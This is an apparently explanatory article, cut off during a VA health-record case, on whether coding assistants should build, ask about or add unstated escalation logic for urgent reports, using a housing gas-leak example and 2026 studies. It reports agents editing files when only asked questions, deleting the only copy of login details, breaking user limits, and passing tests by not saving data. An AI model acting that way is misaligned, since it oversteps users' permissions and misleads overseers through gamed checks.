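# Unstated escalation requirements in ticketing and triage software: should a coding assistant add them, ask, or build only what was requested?

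## What does a request for a ticketing or triage tool leave unsaid?

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or changes software from instructions in ordinary language. Someone who has never programmed can use one to build a small tool for their workplace, such as a page that collects reports from the public and lists them for staff. People who ask for a tool like this often don't say what should happen when a report is urgent. The assistant can then build exactly what the request describes, add some handling of urgent reports on its own initiative, or ask the user first.

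A ticketing tool turns each report into a ticket, a record with a description, a status and usually the name of whoever is handling it. Staff take tickets from a queue. A triage tool also sorts cases by how soon each one needs attention. The term comes from medicine. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes the purpose of triage as sorting patients rapidly and giving priority to those who need care sooner. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the index.

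### Sorting by arrival and sorting by urgency

Taking the oldest ticket first is simple, and fair if waiting harms everyone about equally. It works badly when a few cases get much worse with delay, and worse still as the backlog grows, because urgent tickets then wait behind more ordinary ones. Letting staff choose the order is also risky, because overloaded teams without an agreed rule tend to pick the tickets they like while more urgent ones wait, according to the University of Alaska's *Enterprise Service Management Priority Matrix*.

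IT departments usually deal with this by grading each ticket. Under the Cabinet Office's *Technical incident management guidance*, which covers digital services inside a UK government department, staff judge an incident's impact and urgency. Impact depends on how many staff have lost a service and what work they cannot do. Urgency is how quickly the incident needs to be fixed, given any deadline or workaround and whether the problem is getting worse. A three-by-three grid turns these into a priority. High impact with high or medium urgency gives P1, the top level, while low impact with high urgency gives only P3.

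Emergency medicine in Australia and New Zealand has a comparable scheme. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM)'s *Policy on the Australasian Triage Scale* defines five categories, each with a maximum wait and a target for the share of patients whose assessment and treatment should start within that time.

| Level | Cabinet Office: expected response | ACEM: maximum wait | ACEM: target share of patients |
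|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | Immediate | 100% |
| 2 | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 80% |
| 3 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 75% |
| 4 | 4 hours | 60 minutes | 70% |
| 5 | 1 business day | 120 minutes | 70% |
| 6 | 2 business days | (no such level) | (no such level) |

Both schemes attach a time to every level, but a ranking doesn't need one. The Emergency Severity Index also has five levels, and the Emergency Nurses Association points out that, unlike the Australasian scale, it doesn't set a time limit for a doctor to see the patient. Someone who asks for "a triage tool" could therefore mean a sorted list with or without a deadline on each entry.

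### The housing repairs example

Suppose an employee of a housing association, a non-profit landlord in England, asks a coding assistant for a form where tenants report repairs and a queue that staff work through. The employee doesn't specify an order for the queue, so the assistant uses the usual one, oldest first. The tool works as requested, but when a tenant reports a smell of gas on a Friday evening, the report goes behind every older repair in the queue.

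There are 140 jobs ahead of that report, and staff handle 40 each working day. They clear 120 by the end of Wednesday and reach the gas report around midday on Thursday, more than five and a half days after the tenant sent it.

English law allows far less time than that. Under Awaab's Law, a social landlord must investigate a potential emergency hazard and complete the necessary safety work within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, according to the government's summary page, *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*. The law is named after Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who died in 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould in his home. His parents had complained repeatedly over three years, and their landlord did nothing about the mould. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, in *Awaab's Law* (2026), its guidance on triaging hazards, always classes the risk of a gas explosion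 as an emergency. It also tells anyone who smells gas to contact the National Gas Helpline immediately.

*Awaab's Law* (2025), the government's guidance for the first phase of the law, gives the example of a tenant who mentions damp to a visiting maintenance officer. The landlord counts as aware from that conversation, because the officer is its employee and the landlord is responsible for having internal procedures for reporting and escalation. A message sent through the landlord's own form would very likely start the legal time limit in the same way, and saying that nobody had read it yet would probably not help the landlord much.

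Sorting the queue by urgency would not be enough here, because the tool would also have to alert someone who isn't looking at it. Sorting would put the gas report at the top of the list, but nobody would see it until someone logged in on Monday. If the tenant wrote at seven on Friday evening and the office opens at nine on Monday, the report would wait 62 hours.

### The five parts of escalation logic

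Escalation logic is the part of a tool that gets urgent cases to someone who can act. It has to recognise urgency, rank it, choose who to alert, set a time limit for a response, and fall back on another option if nobody responds in time. A coding assistant can do some of this from general knowledge, but the rest requires facts that only the user has.

A gas leak is easy to recognise. The assistant can put a tick-box on the form ("Can you smell gas?") or search the tenant's text for a few words. It could also list other emergencies, such as carbon monoxide, exposed wiring and total loss of water supply, which are among the government's examples in *Awaab's Law*. Emergencies involving damp are much harder to recognise. In example cases from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, widespread mould in the home of a pregnant tenant with breathing symptoms is an emergency. Mould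 throughout a home with two adults who report no particular vulnerability is "significant", which gives the landlord ten working days to investigate. An isolated patch above a shower, in a household with no health conditions, falls outside the law. A search for the word "mould" would treat all three alike. The ministry deliberately sets no thresholds and asks landlords to use professional judgement, with prompt questions such as whether the damp has affected anyone's health. An assistant could put those questions on the form, but somebody would still have to judge the answers.

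Hospital triage staff have the same difficulty, even though they are better trained. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale* (2024) lists signs that place a patient in a category, such as a significant toxic ingestion or a dangerous envenomation, but marks the whole list "indicative only". The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which users of its index assigned the right level 59% of the time. Placing a patient on a five-point scale is harder than spotting the words "smell of gas", so the 59% figure applies more to the mould cases than to the gas leak.

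Ranking mostly means copying an existing scheme, which an assistant can do. In English social housing, for example, the law sets the bands. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that triage nurses in crowded departments have tended to make the mistake of grading patients by how many beds were free rather than by their condition. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government likewise tells landlords to leave budget and staff availability out of their judgement. Software can avoid this mistake more easily, because a ranking rule accounts for the backlog only if somebody writes that in.

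Choosing who gets the alert is different, because nobody outside the housing association knows who is on call on a Friday night. The Cabinet Office has its staff notify the on-call incident lead for the affected service, and it requires each service team to define its own roles. In its *Incident Priority Matrix*, PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, likewise leaves the customer to define who must respond to a top-priority issue. A coding assistant can write the code that sends a text message, but it can't work out which phone number to use. There may not even be an on-call person, in which case the association must decide how to staff the role before any software can help.

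The time limit falls somewhere in between. An assistant that knows the law might choose 24 hours, but that is the limit for making the home safe. The time allowed for a person to acknowledge the alert has to be much shorter, to leave time for the repair. The Cabinet Office's P1 figure of twenty minutes would be a reasonable suggestion, but it is set for support during office hours. Again, the employee knows or can find out whether the association's on-call worker can answer that fast on a Friday evening.

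A request can also leave out a fallback for when the first person is asleep or has no signal. The code only has to wait, check for an acknowledgement and contact the next person, so it is short, but it is easy to forget. The Cabinet Office expects the incident lead to escalate to senior management if needed, but its guidance gives no alternative contact for when the incident lead does not answer. Individual teams may well cover this in their own manuals. For gas, at least, the form can provide a fallback without a rota by showing the tenant the helpline number.

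So an assistant working alone could write a decent first attempt at recognition and ranking. It could also write working code for the other three parts, with blanks for the names, numbers and minutes, but the tool won't alert anyone until somebody fills those in.

### What the employee might have meant

The employee's request could mean at least three things. They may want the tool itself to escalate urgent reports, messaging the on-call worker as soon as a tenant reports gas. They may only want a notice at the top of the form telling tenants who smell gas to call the emergency number instead of using the form. Or they may want neither, because the association already runs a separate emergency hotline and the form is for routine repairs such as dripping taps.

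That last wish is reasonable, and an assistant that sees only the request cannot rule it out. But it depends on tenants knowing which channel to use, and the tenant in the example chose the wrong one.

People conflate three things when they talk about what a user "wants". The first is the literal request, which covers a form and a queue. The second is what the employee hopes to achieve with them, perhaps getting repairs done sooner or cutting the number of phone calls. The third is the set of background expectations that are too obvious to mention. For example, the employee did not ask for the form to save what tenants type, but would be astonished if it didn't.

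An unstated requirement is something the user would expect of the finished tool but did not put in the request. A fair test is whether the employee, on discovering the gap, would say "of course it should do that". Many features would serve the tool's purpose without passing this test, so an assistant that reasons only from purpose can justify almost any feature. If the aim is faster repairs, for example, automatic booking of contractors and a stock list of spare parts would both help, but the employee expects neither and might be annoyed to find them there.

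By this test, whether escalation logic is required depends on facts that the wording of the request doesn't reveal, such as whether there is an emergency hotline. If there isn't one, the employee would almost certainly be appalled to learn that a gas report had waited until Thursday, so some handling of emergencies is an unstated requirement. A plain queue may be exactly what the employee expected if there is a well-known hotline.

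The legal duty binds the landlord whether or not this employee has heard of it, so the employee could sincerely expect nothing of the tool and still be wrong about what the association needs. The tenants whose cases pass through the tool also have expectations, but they take no part in the conversation with the assistant.

### Three ways to respond

A literal build is software that does what the request says and nothing more. The employee gets the form and the queue, with no unrequested features to switch off. The main drawback is silent omission, which means leaving out an unstated requirement without telling the user that it is missing. Much of the harm comes from the user not knowing. If the assistant delivers the same code with one sentence explaining that urgent reports wait their turn like all the others, the employee can ask for a change or decide that the hotline covers it. Researchers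 have measured how often coding assistants miss unstated requirements on related tasks, but no published study appears to have measured missing escalation logic directly.

An unrequested addition is a feature the assistant builds that the request did not mention, such as an automatic text to the on-call worker. If the employee had no hotline and had not thought about weekends, this could prevent an explosion. The usual objection is that it is paternalistic, meaning roughly that the assistant substitutes its own judgement for the employee's in a matter that is the employee's to decide. Someone also has to maintain the feature, and it will sometimes raise false alarms about cases that are not urgent.

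A clarifying question is one the assistant asks because the answer would change what it builds. Asking "What should happen if a tenant reports a gas leak at the weekend?" would show which of the three wishes above the employee has, and it might prompt them to mention the rota. But the employee has to stop and answer, may not know the answer, and may have turned to an assistant to avoid writing a long specification. An agent meant to work unaided through the afternoon may sit idle until they come back.

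An assistant can combine these responses by putting the gas notice on the form, then saying in its closing message that it has done so and how to remove it. This is a stated assumption, meaning a choice the assistant makes on the user's behalf and reports plainly so that the user can reverse it. It interrupts nobody, but it depends on the employee reading the message.

The burdens also fall on different people. The employee usually loses a minute or two to friction, and an unrequested addition bypasses their judgement. A false alarm wakes the on-call worker. The harm from a silent omission falls mainly on the tenant who smelled gas. That harm is rare and possibly fatal, so it is hard to weigh against a minute of an employee's time without at least rough numbers.

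## How often do coding assistants miss requirements that nobody stated?

No study appears to measure missing escalation logic directly, so the evidence comes from related tasks, such as phone automation, construction safety calculators and programs that must comply with a regulation. Failure rates range from 6% to well over half, partly because the tasks and pass marks differ so much. These studies are better evidence of what makes an omission likely than of how often an assistant would omit escalation for the gas report.

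### Do Not Disturb and other phone requests

The most direct test of unstated requirements involves no programming. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models as AI agents in 205 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a simple request to carry out on a simulated iPhone, such as deleting old documents or connecting a colleague's headphones. Another AI model simulated the phone from a file that listed the apps, their settings and what each action would change.

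The agent received the request and the available actions, but not the pass criteria. A typical scenario had three to five criteria. The agent could take up to fifty steps, one action at a time, and could look up settings or calendar entries before changing anything. Another model then compared the agent's actions and the phone's final state with the criteria, and the agent passed only if it met all of them.

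In one example, a user at a medical appointment says "Turn on Do Not Disturb", which silences calls and notifications. The user may well want emergency contacts to get through, so the agent should consider an exception for them. The housing queue has the same problem. A setup that suits ordinary messages also holds back urgent ones, and the user didn't mention the exception because they were thinking about ordinary messages. The phone agent has an easier job, though, because it can look for the contacts, while a coding assistant usually has no rota to check.

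The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%, and the weakest model 4.9%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in a scenario, but only a little under half in the scenarios it failed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter studied 156 runs in which an agent met some criteria but not all, concentrating on cases where it could have found the missing information. They describe three patterns:

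- Agents acted without looking around first. A user at a lecture asked for help with captions, and most agents turned captions on for the phone. The lecture room's Apple TV was playing the audio, and it had its own caption setting. One lookup would have revealed this.
- Agents switched on a feature but not the settings it depends on. A user at a theatre rehearsal asked for visual call alerts. Agents enabled the flashing light but missed a second setting that lets it flash while the phone is on silent, so no alert would ever appear.
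- Agents changed something for a temporary purpose and never changed it back. A user who wanted fewer distractions while reading lost the background sounds that they normally kept on.

Of these, the flashing light is most like a failed escalation, because code that texts the on-call worker is just as useless if the phone number is blank.

The 48.3% comes from scenarios designed to make agents fail, so it doesn't estimate how often agents succeed on everyday requests. When an agent passed a draft scenario, a model revised the scenario to make the agent fail. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely. Dropping the scenarios that every leading model passed must have lowered the scores, though dropping those that none could pass had the opposite effect.

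The agents also couldn't ask the user questions, whereas newer benchmarks such as *SWE-Clar* (2026) and *ICAE-Bench* (2026) let a coding agent question a simulated client.

Newer models have replaced all sixteen of those tested, and the study gives only weak grounds for expecting them to do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successor GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Letting models think for longer changed their scores by between minus 3.4 and plus 1.5 percentage points. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on noticing needs that a user had only implied in conversation. Scores on six standard benchmarks only weakly predicted one of the skills it measured, offering something useful after finishing the task. Progress on other tests therefore doesn't settle whether a model has improved at this. Newer models may have improved a great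 deal, but someone would have to run the test again to find out.

### Security rules that users leave out

Security is a well-studied kind of unstated requirement in software. People who ask for a login page rarely specify that it must keep out unauthorized users. In one case from *VibeContract* (2026), GPT-5.2 Instant received the request "Build an ATM Java project for me" and wrote a bank account class that would accept a negative opening balance. This single example doesn't show how often assistants miss such requirements.

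*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) gives rates for failures caused by security rules that the request doesn't state. Vibe coding means describing software to an AI system and accepting the code more or less unread. The rate of failures from unstated rules was 24.2% with the basic prompt and 6.1% when the prompt asked for something production-ready.

That drop is encouraging because the longer prompt didn't have to list the missing rules. The agents could evidently apply most of them once the prompt gave a reason to. A housing employee who added "this will be used by real tenants" might get a similar benefit, although nobody has tested that for escalation. However, in 90 of 434 relevant runs (20.7%), the agent identified the security risk and still delivered the insecure code.

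*SecureVibe* (2026) points to a likely reason. Agents that produced working but insecure code were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for the hidden risks. If the same is true of escalation, an assistant that starts coding immediately is more likely to forget to handle weekends than one that first works out who will use the tool and when.

### Safety tools for building sites

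The housing employee can't program and wants a tool for work where mistakes can injure people. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, studied a similar situation in construction. No construction staff took part. Instead, an AI model wrote 150 requests for safety tools in the voices of three invented people, fifty for each. The safety manager cites regulations and supplies the measurements. The foreman is in a hurry and writes informally, but generally includes most of the context. The worker is vague and leaves out figures the calculation needs.

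Three small models, GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each answered every request, which produced 450 short programs. Uddin ran all the programs and had a larger model grade the results against United States workplace safety rules. Two software developers graded 90 of the programs by hand, and their grades agreed closely with the larger model's.

Uddin defines a silent failure as a program that runs without an error but gets the safety rules wrong. Of the 384 programs that ran, 174 (45.3%) failed this way. GPT-4o-Mini had the highest rate at 56.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku the lowest at 35.3%. The 45.3% isn't a rate of missed requirements, because a program can fail silently without leaving out a feature. For example, a scaffold calculator that uses a safety factor of two where the rules require four has the feature but applies the wrong rule.

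A less prominent result comes closer to measuring how often assistants miss unstated requirements. In 142 of the 450 programs (31.6%), the output was a bare number, such as a maximum load, with no statement of whether the job was safe. Someone who asks for a safety tool would normally expect it to warn them. However, some of the requests more or less asked for a verdict, so not all of these omissions involve an unstated requirement.

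How often the programs contained invented values, such as an assumed soil type for a trench, also depended on who was asking. The rate was 64.7% for the safety manager, 82.0% for the foreman and 87.3% for the worker, though the difference between the last two could be chance. Uddin concludes that informality and stress in the request make models invent more.

Uddin's study can't show that a casual request leads to a more dangerous tool, because it doesn't split the silent failures by persona. The worker's requests were more casual, but they also contained fewer numbers, so the models had more blanks to fill. A standing instruction also told the models to put in realistic test values for any missing information. (The paper defines this measure in two opposite ways, once counting invention as "true" and once counting a warning. Given the instruction, invention is the more plausible reading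 of such high rates.) The study does show that these models would fill gaps with guesses when told to. A coding assistant also fills a gap with a guess when it picks a time limit or a list of emergencies without mentioning it.

### Hidden rules written as logic

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, found a way to check unstated requirements without relying on anyone's opinion of the result. They started from real rules on online payments, health records and connected home devices. They then turned these into formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order in which things happen. Every rule had to take one of two forms:

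$$\neg((\neg P_1)\,\mathcal{U}\,P_2) \qquad\qquad \square(P_1 \rightarrow \diamond P_2)$$

The formula on the left forbids action $P_2$ until $P_1$ has happened. For example, a program mustn't grant access to an account before verifying the user. In the formula on the right, the square means "always" and the diamond means "eventually", so whenever $P_1$ happens, $P_2$ has to follow at some point.

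The formula on the right can express an escalation rule, where $P_1$ is a tenant reporting a smell of gas and $P_2$ is an alert to the on-call worker. A plain queue breaks this rule because it never sends the alert. But the formula only requires the alert to come eventually, so an alert days later would satisfy it as well as a prompt one. Testing escalation with this method would require adding a deadline.

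To make each task, the researchers' software searched for a sequence of steps that achieved a goal and obeyed every rule. The researchers then deleted the safety steps and had a model turn the rest into a request. For example, "create user, verify, grant access" would become "Create a user and grant them access." The model under test had to write a Python program that restored the missing step. The 240 tasks came in matched pairs, with one request giving only the goal and the other listing the ordinary steps in order.

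Automatic checks tested whether the program did the job and whether it followed the rules. Song and colleagues call it an "unsafe success" when a program does the job by breaking a rule. The housing tool comes close to this when it works as requested and the gas report sits in the queue.

GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on the payment tasks, where only four of the available functions concerned safety. On the home-device tasks, which had ten such functions, it scored 75% when the request listed the steps but 28% when it gave only the goal. A program had to do the job and obey the rules to count, so some of the failures were programs that didn't work. But Song and colleagues also found that Gemini-Pro's rate of unsafe success on the healthcare tasks rose significantly when the request gave only the goal. Its rate of leaving out required safety actions on those tasks was 57%.

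The drop from 75% to 28% is worrying for the housing example, because people who can't program tend to describe what they want rather than the steps. Song and colleagues also made the task easier by giving every model the full text of the regulation. The housing employee is unlikely to paste in Awaab's Law, so the assistant would have to remember it and notice that it applies. But the danger of a gas leak is much more obvious than a clause in a payments directive, and an assistant could account for it without knowing any law.

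### Why a missing alarm is hard to notice

If an assistant leaves the submit button off the form, the employee finds out within a minute, but a missing alert has no visible effect until an urgent report arrives and nobody responds.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who ran into this problem repeatedly. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, with scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records. She could check a page by trying it in a private test version, but she had no similar way to tell whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. The clearest failures were in these hidden parts.

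Several backup monitors, for example, confirmed that certain backup steps had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an error. Another report calculated its pass rate from only the checks that had returned a result. If twenty of a hundred checks never start and the other eighty pass, such a report shows 100%.

The most disruptive service incident occurred when a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted automatic recovery.

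Similarly, the housing employee will probably test the new tool by reporting a dripping tap and watching the report appear in the queue. They would discover that urgent reports go no further only if they thought to send one outside office hours and wait for somebody's phone to ring. But an employee who thought of that would probably have mentioned the need for an alert in the request. A tool with an alert can also fail in this way later, for instance if the on-call worker changes their number.

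The operator in the case study learned to cause failures on purpose to see whether the matching check caught them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla studied one person and one platform, so they can't say how common such failures are. Her method also only works for failures somebody has thought of.

### Why tests written from the request don't help

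Coding assistants often write tests along with the code, and a user may wrongly conclude that nothing is missing when the tests pass. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains this mistake by distinguishing what people want from the requirements that somebody has written down, and calls the difference the requirement gap.

If every test checks something that the written requirements imply, a program that meets those requirements will pass every test, even if people wanted the alert and it isn't in the requirements. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal that the alert was missing, and neither would a mathematical proof that the program meets the requirements.

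For the housing tool, the assistant might test that a submitted report appears in the queue, that a finished job disappears, and that the older of two reports comes first. The tool passes all three tests. If somebody later changes it to put gas reports at the top, the last test will fail, and an assistant told to keep the tests passing might undo the change.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a case where the unstated requirement was even more obvious than an emergency alert. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster by not saving the data. The new version still passed every correctness test because the test values were predictable, so the program could regenerate them when asked. Nobody had specified that the store must save the data it receives, and the researchers admit that they hadn't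 thought to.

Having a second AI system review the code may not help much. It can catch ordinary bugs, but if it works from the same request, it has no more reason than the first to look for an alert. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about monitors that an assistant derives from the stated requirements.

Even when requirements are stated, ordinary tests often miss violations of them. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 coding-agent solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. The agents used fairly recent models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. An AI auditor compared each solution with its task description and wrote new tests for anything it suspected was missing. The new tests showed that 1,545 of the solutions (34.4%) broke a requirement of their task.

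The auditor had to base each new test on the task description, and a known correct solution had to pass it. If the description didn't make clear whether a behaviour was required, Yao and colleagues counted that as a fault in the description, not the solution. This is fair to the agents, but it means a missing gas alert probably wouldn't count among the 34.4%.

A check can do better when it draws on a source other than the request. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on 186 coding tasks in which a second model prompted the agent with the safety-critical actions it still had to perform. Most of the improvement came from fixing unsafe programs that had already passed their functional tests. In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the operator had her checks compared with four outside lists of security concerns that had not been used to write them. The checks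 covered 69 of the 84 items, leaving 15 for her to look into. For a repairs tool, the outside source could be the government's list of emergency hazards or a colleague who has worked the Friday evening shift.

### An experiment that would measure missing escalation logic

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It could start with about two hundred short requests from different workplaces for tools to handle, for example, housing repairs, messages to a clinic or faults in school buildings. Some requests should mention a separate emergency hotline. Others should be for tools that handle nothing urgent, such as a queue for stationery orders.

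People who do these jobs would say what they expected each finished tool to do, using the "of course it should do that" test, before seeing any assistant's work. The researchers would keep the easy requests, because dropping them would make the results as hard to interpret as the 48.3% figure.

Several current assistants would then build every tool. The researchers would run each tool with a simulated clock and a fake text-message service, submit an urgent report at seven on a Friday evening, and leave any alert unanswered.

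| Part of escalation logic | What the researchers would check |
|---|---|
| Recognising urgency | Whether the tool treats a smell of gas differently from a dripping tap |
| Ranking | Whether the urgent report goes ahead of older routine ones |
| Choosing who to alert | Whether a message goes to the contact in the settings, and whether the tool warns staff if that setting is blank |
| Time limit | Whether the tool notices that nobody has acknowledged the message |
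| Fallback | Whether it then tries someone else |

They would also read what the assistant told the user on delivery, since a missing part counts as a silent omission only if the assistant didn't mention it. If the staff expected escalation for 130 of the requests and the true rate of silent omission was 30%, one run per request would estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points.

The same requests could settle the question that Uddin's study leaves open. The researchers would write each request twice with identical facts, once in a formal tone and once in a hurried one, so only tone could explain any difference in the tools. The stationery requests would show how often an assistant adds unnecessary alerts. Without them, an assistant whose tools text the on-call worker about every report would look close to perfect.

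## When is it right to build only what was asked?

An assistant that builds only the form and the queue, with no alert, may have given the housing employee everything they needed. If the association already has an emergency hotline, an alert from the form would create a second emergency channel that nobody staffs. Unlike the assistant, the employee knows whether there is a hotline, and may not have asked for alerts because they aren't needed.

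The tool may also be a prototype. An employee who only wants to show a manager what a repairs form could look like will fill it with made-up reports of dripping taps, and no tenant depends on the result. Working alerts would be a nuisance at this stage, because a made-up report of a gas leak could wake an on-call worker.

A literal build is also easier to supervise, because the employee can compare the tool with the request and see whether anything is missing or wrong. If the assistant adds features, the employee also has to look for things they never thought of. And if the assistant adds whatever seems useful, the employee may welcome an alert but not the next thing it does without being asked.

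### Agents that exceed their instructions

There is good evidence that coding agents do things nobody asked for. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had an AI model continue in the user's place. In one set of tests, the stand-in user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a program was slow, so the agent had no reason to change anything. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When asked how feasible a change would be, one agent replied that it was fully feasible and already done.

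Some of these edits were trivial. A person checked ten of the verdicts, which came from another AI model, and disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo still count such edits, which is reasonable because the user hadn't asked for them. Without them, only a little over half of the flagged sessions would remain, though ten checks are too few for a precise figure.

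*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more dangerous behaviour in 500 scenarios, each of which gave an agent a harmless task that it could take too far. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

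Agents went beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let them act fairly freely. In OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, they did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code, so the surrounding software mattered at least as much as the model.

Telling the agent its limits helped, but it's unclear how much. Removing a passage that set out what the user allowed raised one rate from 0% to 17.1% on 76 hand-picked scenarios, but made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points on the larger, more varied set.

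An assistant that adds a text-message service because it would help tenants has better intentions than an agent that deletes a file, but both treat the user's goal as permission for whatever seems to serve it. Deleting a file is still very different from adding an alert, and neither team measured unrequested features.

Users also complain that agents break explicit instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users had reported on GitHub. In 221 of them (40.4%), the agent had violated an instruction or limit set by the user. One user told an agent to add new code without touching any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. Because the data cover only reported failures, they can't show how often agents disobey, but they help explain why a user might prefer an assistant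 that sticks to the request.

But sticking to the instructions can mean changing more code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents projects with outdated standing instructions. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. The users presumably wanted their software to keep working, but the instruction file didn't include that requirement.

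### The cost of reviewing unrequested code

Someone has to check any code an assistant adds beyond the request. On shared software projects, a person or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, which others can comment on before someone merges it. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that larger changes by agents tended to draw more comments and reviews. Earlier work had found only a weak link between a change's size and the time it took to merge, so a quick merge doesn't mean a change took little attention.

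In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and rejected some of the others because of their size. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The researchers suggest the agents' pull requests may have merged faster because their changes were narrower.

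None of these researchers measured the harm from unrequested code specifically, and a large change may contain only what somebody asked for. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a closer example, but it is a single case. The task was to add one option to Astropy, an astronomy software library. An agent working alone did this in 24 lines, and its code passed the hidden tests. In a second attempt, other AI models reviewed the work, and one review included a question about what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The agent then wrote that function, and the resulting 32-line version failed the tests. That version also removed an existing setting, so the new function may not have caused the failure.

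That reviewer's question is similar to "What if a tenant reports gas at the weekend?" An assistant can always think of more questions like these, and most of them don't justify more code. The gas question does better on the "of course it should do that" test.

The review argument is also weaker for the housing employee than for a professional developer. Even professionals have let a lot of agents' code through without a recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though someone may have read them without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the unreviewed share fell from over 50% around May 2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. The figures differ partly because the 61.38% pools all pull requests, so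 the busiest projects dominate, while the 12% comes from calculating a rate for each project first.

The employee can't read code, so they wouldn't review the extra lines or the original ones. They can check a plain description of what the tool does.

### Choosing the order of the queue

The assistant cannot build only what the employee asked for, because they asked for a queue without mentioning its order, and a queue has to have one. Whatever order the assistant picks will determine how long the gas report waits.

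| Queue order | When staff reach the Friday evening gas report |
|---|---|
| Oldest first | Around midday on Thursday, after the 140 jobs ahead of it |
| Newest first | After every report that arrives later, which could mean never if reports come in as fast as staff clear them |
| Staff choose | When somebody happens to notice it |
| Gas reports first | At nine on Monday, when the office opens |

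In both rows the assistant made a choice for the employee, and the two choices differ by about three days. It would be odd to call the top row neutral and only the bottom row an intervention.

Someone who favours literal builds can fairly argue that an assistant that sorts stationery orders oldest first is following convention rather than imposing its own judgement. But the convention for urgent cases is to take the most urgent first. To decide which convention suits a landlord's repairs queue, the assistant has to consider whether some repairs are urgent, which is the judgement that a literal build was supposed to avoid.

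Al Hasan and Biswas describe a similar case. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset, apparently without naming a price level, so the agent had to choose one. It picked a large database at $375 a month without checking how much data there was or warning the developer about the cost. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for a setup that should have cost roughly $30.

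The queue-order argument doesn't apply to alerts. A queue needs an order but can work without sending text messages, so a tool with no alert can be what the employee asked for.

Much of the argument for building only what was asked therefore holds for alerts. The assistant still doesn't have the on-call worker's number, and using a message service means setting up an account, paying a bill and maintaining code. Putting gas reports first takes only a tick-box and a few lines of code, so the argument for small changes is a very weak objection to it.

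The employee's knowledge of the organisation does less to justify silence about the queue's order. They may know that gas reports can't wait until Thursday, but that only helps if they find out how the queue works. Predictability also does less to justify silence, because a user who doesn't know the order can't predict what the tool will do, however faithfully the assistant followed the request.

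A plain oldest-first queue is sensible if the employee has said that emergencies go through a hotline, or if the tool handles nothing urgent. It's also fine for a prototype, as long as nobody sends the link to real tenants.

### The unknown queue at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Software can lose urgent items without anyone noticing, and this has harmed patients at a US hospital. In October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to use a new electronic health record from Cerner. The VA Office of Inspector General's *New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022) describes what went wrong.

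A doctor who ordered a scan or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list included locations that the software couldn't match to that type of order. If the doctor picked one of these, the software accepted the order as successful but sent it to a holding list called the "unknown queue", so the intended clinic never received it. The doctor got no warning, and the hospital's staff couldn't see the queue.

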